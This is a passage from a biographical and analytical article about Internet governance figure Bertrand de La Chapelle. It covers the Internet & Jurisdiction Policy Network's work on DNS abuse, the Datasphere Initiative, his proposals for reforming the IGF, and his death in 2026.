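Another possible legacy is NetBeacon, a free service that sends complaints about abusive domains to the right company. PIR's DNS Abuse Institute, created in 2021, built the service. *Achieving Multi-Stakeholder Progress on DNS Abuse* (2022), which de La Chapelle wrote with Ajith Francis, the network's director of policy programmes, stated that discussions in the contact group "directly seeded" the institute and that NetBeacon followed the group's blueprint. PIR confirms that the definition drew on the network's work, but its account of NetBeacon gives more weight to SSAC and an ICANN security review, both of which had called for a central reporting system in 2021, so the blueprint was probably one influence among several.

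In March 2021 the network gathered its guidance on domains into a toolkit for domain operators and legislators, which CircleID (2021) presented as practical help with technical abuse. The toolkit covered what to include in a complaint and how to choose a proportionate response. That month, domain registries referred in their own guidance to the network's paper on the technical options open to registries.

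The other two programmes, on data and content, also issued recommendations, and the network released 13 documents across all three programmes in 2020. But it is difficult to trace any law or company policy to the work on data and content. When the European Union adopted its rules on cross-border electronic evidence in June 2023, the network published an analysis and a diagram of how they worked. These were useful to people who had to apply the rules, but they don't show that the network influenced the rules themselves.

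The network's best-known report is the *Global Status Report* of November 2019. In its survey of experts, which de La Chapelle quoted in his 2020 essay, 95% expected cross-border legal problems to become more acute within three years, and only 15% thought the right institutions already existed. The report's author, the law professor Dan Svantesson, had been one of the observatory's experts since 2012, so the figures are best read as the view of specialists close to the network. The network also produced a regional report on Latin America and the Caribbean with a UN economic commission in 2020, and an online course for African policymakers in 2023.

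A G7 working group on cyber issues supported the network's continued work in 2018, and reports by the UN Secretary-General mentioned its conferences. This shows that governments took the network seriously, though it is much easier for a government to praise a process than to change its laws.

### Money, membership and a narrow definition

Funding is the most obvious ground for criticism. Google and Disney had sent people to the Stanford workshop, and PIR was subject to the rules on domains that the network was discussing. Domain companies also had an interest in a short list of abuses that left out website content. When they proposed the contract negotiations, they asked ICANN to exclude content from those too. De La Chapelle stated in his 2014 declaration that there was a "clear separation" between the project's activities and its funders' interests in ICANN policy. The project had also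 promised to seek money from all kinds of participants to protect its neutrality. Neither assurance removes the conflict of interest, but the short list can be defended on other grounds, because switching off a whole domain is a crude way to deal with one page, and countries disagree much more about speech than about phishing.

Another problem is that nobody elected the contact groups, and the secretariat identified the relevant participants itself. De La Chapelle and Francis accepted that the domains group, with about 50 members, did not include everyone. They had wanted a representative group that could build trust, and spent most of the first three years on that. They argued that progress depends on bringing together people with the power to act and people who feel the effects, and that such groups supply ideas to formal bodies like ICANN. This defence is reasonable for proposals that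 a formal body later examines, as happened with the definition, but less convincing for recommendations that companies adopt directly.

The definition also has critics. SSAC found parts of it "limited" and warned that no fixed list could keep up with new kinds of crime. It also recorded the complaint that many countries' laws define spam more broadly. In October 2025 the ICANN Business Constituency, which represents commercial users, objected to ICANN's reliance on SSAC for a definition in its *BC Comment on The Preliminary Issue Report on a Policy Development Process* (2025). SSAC had written that defining abuse was not the purpose of its report. De La Chapelle defended the list on the grounds that it concentrates on serious abuses for which action against a domain is easiest to justify. SSAC proposed regular review, which would keep the list short while allowing it to change.

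The new contracts have not ended DNS abuse. CircleID's *Attacking DNS Abuse* calls them a step in the right direction but argues that ICANN needs stronger tools. In August 2025, ICANN's policy council asked for a study of possible further rules, and ICANN (2025) published the final version that December.

### The network in 2025 and 2026

De La Chapelle still represented I and J in public in about 2025. Digital Watch's *WS #280 the DNS Trust Horizon Safeguarding Digital Identity* lists him as I and J's executive director at an IGF workshop, and the network's website still gave him that title in July 2026, a month before he died.

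In January 2026 the most recent item on the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's news page was from September 2023 and announced a talk by de La Chapelle on electronic evidence. The *Retrospect* database had stopped at July 2022. The network began with private meetings and may have continued that way, so these gaps do not prove that its work had ended. But in November 2022 de La Chapelle and Francis had said that the contact group would take up harmful content and domains "in the coming months", and none of the news items from April 2023 onwards concerns that work.

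## What did he work on in his last years, and what continues after his death?

In 2021 I and J began incubating the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation de La Chapelle founded with Lorrayne Porciuncula. It dealt with the rules for all kinds of data, a much wider subject than conflicts between national laws. Porciuncula ran it as executive director, and de La Chapelle became Chief Vision Officer while continuing to direct I and J. In 2024 and 2025 he also campaigned to reform the IGF.

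### The Datasphere Initiative

The founders wanted people to think of all data, together with the people and rules that shape it, as one system called the datasphere, and to govern it jointly. Governments often argue about data as a choice between two policies. They can let it cross borders freely, which suits companies that serve many countries from a few data centres. Under the other policy, data localisation, they make companies store data inside the country in the hope of keeping it within reach of their own courts and regulators.

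A localisation law determines where the server holding a hospital's patient records is located, but this resolves few of the questions about the records. Researchers abroad may need the records, patients expect confidentiality, and the software supplier has its own contract terms. All these people and rules are part of the datasphere.

De La Chapelle had been moving towards this idea since at least 2020, when he wrote in a paper on conflicts of laws that somebody now had to manage a "nongeographical digital commons". He took the argument further in a talk at Aspen Institute France, a discussion forum, on 21 October 2021. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *Governing the Datasphere Presentation* (2021), he described the datasphere as fundamentally transnational and argued that governing it would require deeply innovative international cooperation.

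The public launch took place online on 5 April 2022, to coincide with a G7 multistakeholder meeting under Germany's presidency. Almost 300 people from over 70 countries attended, according to *What Chief Data Officers Need To Know About the Datasphere Initiative* (Porciuncula and Rossini, 2025), which dates from soon after the launch and was later updated. Porciuncula told the audience that people misunderstand data even though it is all around them. She called the datasphere a complex adaptive system, roughly one whose parts keep reacting to one another, so traditional tools are poorly suited to managing it.

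The speakers wanted different things from it. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Datasphere Initiative* (2022) records that Demi Getschko of the Brazilian Network Information Center listed data sovereignty among the pillars of a new model. Shamika Sirimanne of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, wanted data to move as freely as possible, with the gains shared fairly and the UN playing a critical role. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa complained that companies in Africa mostly extracted data. Microsoft's Christopher Calabrese talked about using data to cut carbon emissions and fight disease. They could all support a "collaboratively governed" datasphere, partly because doing so did not yet require any of them to give anything up.

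The concept's main weakness is its breadth, which leaves open who should decide when the people inside the system disagree. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the Internet's inventors, came closest to the problem when he said that the datasphere would need access control and that some institutions would have to manage it. De La Chapelle, who spoke last, announced a platform for dialogue, an "intelligence hub" to gather evidence and a lab to try out new tools and rules, but he did not propose an institution to manage access. I and J had started in much the same way, by collecting cases and getting people to talk.

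The organisation released its first large product, the *Datasphere Governance Atlas*, at the launch. Its researchers used public information to describe 261 organisations working on data governance, including where they operated and their aims. The atlas was useful as a directory, and it also proposed a common vocabulary and came with an interactive dashboard. Porciuncula and Rossini took the results as evidence that the field needed more cooperation across sectors, though a count of organisations cannot show whether they would be willing to cooperate.

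With support from the British government, the lab prepared a report to examine whether sandboxes could help data move across borders. Sandboxes let organisations test a new product or way of sharing data under supervision before regulators settle the permanent rules. A cross-border sandbox is harder to run than a domestic one because regulators in several countries have to agree to the same experiment. The organisation also ran a fellowship programme and brought together more than 60 AI engineers to test ways of mapping the datasphere visually.

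By 2024 the Datasphere Initiative was working on data for artificial intelligence. That spring it held two workshops on "charters", under which a community could govern its own data while letting others use it. The workshop on 16 May dealt with access to data for AI, according to the Initiative's *Data Sharing and Access Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Initiative also planned a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, to design AI sandboxes for Africa. De La Chapelle's share in these projects is uncertain. Porciuncula managed the organisation and Carolina Rossini, its head of impact and partnerships, presented the atlas, so de La Chapelle probably contributed more to the ideas than to the products.

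### The two NETmundial meetings

De La Chapelle also took part in both NETmundial meetings in Brazil. The Brazilian government called the first, held in São Paulo in April 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Governments, companies, civil society and technical experts adopted a non-binding statement of principles for Internet governance, which de La Chapelle discussed in a comment on CircleID the next month. The IGF had never negotiated such a text, so NETmundial tested whether these groups could agree on one.

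NETmundial+10 followed in 2024 and produced another statement, along with the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines on how to run multistakeholder processes well. Its supporters presented the statement in the six official UN languages at the June 2025 forum, according to the IGF (2025).

The accounts of his role were written after his death. CGI.br, the Brazilian steering committee, called him "a key figure in the success" of the 2014 and 2024 meetings, but it was writing a tribute to a friend about events in its own country. Domain Brief credited him with helping to shape the 2014 meeting but said only that he was present at the 2024 one. Neither account credits him with a particular task or passage of the texts, so his influence on what the meetings adopted remains unproven. His ties with Brazil lasted, and in 2025 he spoke at a seminar for the twentieth anniversary of Cetic.br, the country's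 research centre on the information society.

### "A constitutional moment" for the IGF

In 2025, twenty years after the Tunis summit, the UN reviewed the results of WSIS. This WSIS+20 review also covered the future of the IGF, and most contributors who wrote about the forum asked the UN to extend its mandate or make it permanent. De La Chapelle thought this was "totally insufficient". He explained why in *A Constitutional Moment for the IGF*, an essay he published on CircleID between the forum's June meeting in Norway and mid-October.

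He admired the IGF. He called it the only institutional innovation in Internet governance in twenty years and pointed out that more than 175 national and regional forums had grown up around it. But he considered these achievements "a sort of miracle", given the forum's limitations. Its secretariat was short of staff and money. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, on which he had once sat, lacked the authority to work as a proper programme committee. The IGF had to find a new host country every year and had needed an emergency rescue three times. The reports written after each meeting were, in his view, a treasure trove that nobody used.

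He proposed a thorough review in 2026, starting with the forum's mandate. This was still the 12-point list that governments had agreed in 2005, which mixed up the IGF's purpose, topics and outputs. He wanted the IGF to be something between an annual conversation and a negotiating body. It would spot new problems early and describe them from every side, and other institutions would then deal with them.

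The review would also draw up a charter, "a sort of constitution", setting out the powers of the secretariat and the advisory group and how independent of the UN the forum should be. Finally, it would connect the IGF to intergovernmental negotiations. He complained that the forum's debates did not systematically reach negotiators, and that negotiators did not use the forum to consult anyone. A multistakeholder group inspired by WGIG, the working group that had proposed the forum in 2005, would carry out the review. He had spoken at a reunion of WGIG in 2025, Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward*.

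He argued that funders would not give the IGF more money until they could see where it was going, so reform had to come first. But he also blamed much of the forum's poor performance on its lack of resources, so he was asking an understaffed institution to go through a demanding review before it got any help. Anriette Esterhuysen, a former chair of the advisory group, replied on 16 October. She agreed that it was a mistake to discuss funding without a plan, but doubted that money was the largest part of the problem. She thought the IGF had kept adding activities without strengthening its core. She also wanted to know what the secretariat and its parent department at the UN believed they needed, which his essay had not covered.

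De La Chapelle credited the forum's success to its flexibility and wanted the charter to preserve as much of it as possible. But reopening the IGF's mandate would also give governments that disliked the forum a chance to narrow that mandate, a political risk he did not discuss. His case is strongest on the charter, since the IGF could clarify who does what without reopening the mandate.

De La Chapelle also submitted the proposal to the UN review. On 8 December 2025, with the negotiations nearly over, he offered wording that called on the IGF to review its "organizational evolution" by the end of 2026 (de La Chapelle, 2025, *Proposed edits on WSIS+20 Rev.2 Document*). This was more modest than what the essay proposed, because the IGF would conduct the review itself and the wording did not mention its mandate.

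The forum did receive a permanent mandate, as some contributors had requested, but discussion about its structure continued. The newsletter Internet Exchange treated permanence as an opportunity to rethink how the annual meeting is governed and run, and to give the national and regional forums more say. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), from the German domain registry DENIC, named the IGF's future as one of the two topics that dominated the Internet governance debate that spring. De La Chapelle died four months before the deadline he had suggested for the review.

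### Artificial intelligence

The other topic on DENIC's list was the search for global arrangements for AI. The World Policy Conference, an annual meeting on international affairs, describes de La Chapelle in an undated profile as an internationally recognised expert on Internet and AI policy with more than 25 years' experience. The 25 years fit his work on the Internet, but none of the posts listed in the profile, at I and J, ICANN, the Foreign Ministry and Virtools, was mainly about AI. The conference's April 2026 meeting in Chantilly included a plenary on AI agents and a workshop on AI and power, but the World Policy Conference's *Agenda* (2026) does not list him as a speaker.

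On 15 December 2024, he spoke from the floor at an IGF session in Riyadh on AI, data and Internet governance. According to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #61 Accelerating progress for unified digital cooperation* (2024), he was among those who wanted to update the vision and structures of WSIS to match current technology, and he proposed a dedicated effort to discuss new institutional arrangements. His proposal did not include rules for AI itself. Several panellists preferred to strengthen existing institutions.

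He returned to AI in the 2025 essay as an example of how quickly the IGF could put a new subject on its agenda. He argued that intergovernmental bodies usually need governments to agree before they can discuss a subject, and that the delay can make the problem harder to solve. This is a fair point, but the IGF takes no decisions, so an early discussion there helps only if somebody else acts on it.

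He evidently thought about AI more broadly than this. Porciuncula remembered him taking out notes written with a fountain pen to explain an idea about where the technology was heading, but she did not say what the idea was.

### Death and succession

De La Chapelle died on 26 August 2026, aged 67. Murphy reported two days later that his death was unexpected and had shocked colleagues. I and J and the Datasphere Initiative announced his death jointly. Their announcement, published as the Datasphere Initiative's *In Loving Memory of Bertrand de La Chapelle* (2026), called him "a titan" of Internet policy.

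The personal tributes give more detail about how he worked. In a letter written the day after he died, Porciuncula called him "a madly optimistic visionary" who would bring up a video on genetics or a book on architecture in the middle of a conversation about Internet governance. She also described him as a mentor who listened and gave her the drive to lead. Writing for Afnic the same day, Bonis said it was almost impossible to summarise his friend's thinking, and that de La Chapelle was rarely brief himself.

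In September more than a hundred colleagues and friends gathered online to remember him. The Datasphere Initiative has since announced plans for a non-profit organisation in his name, which would support fellowships for future leaders in Internet and global governance. People can register their interest, but the announcement gives no opening date or budget.

Porciuncula still leads the Datasphere Initiative. The change is greater at I and J because he had directed it since its launch in 2012. The joint announcement did not name his successor there.
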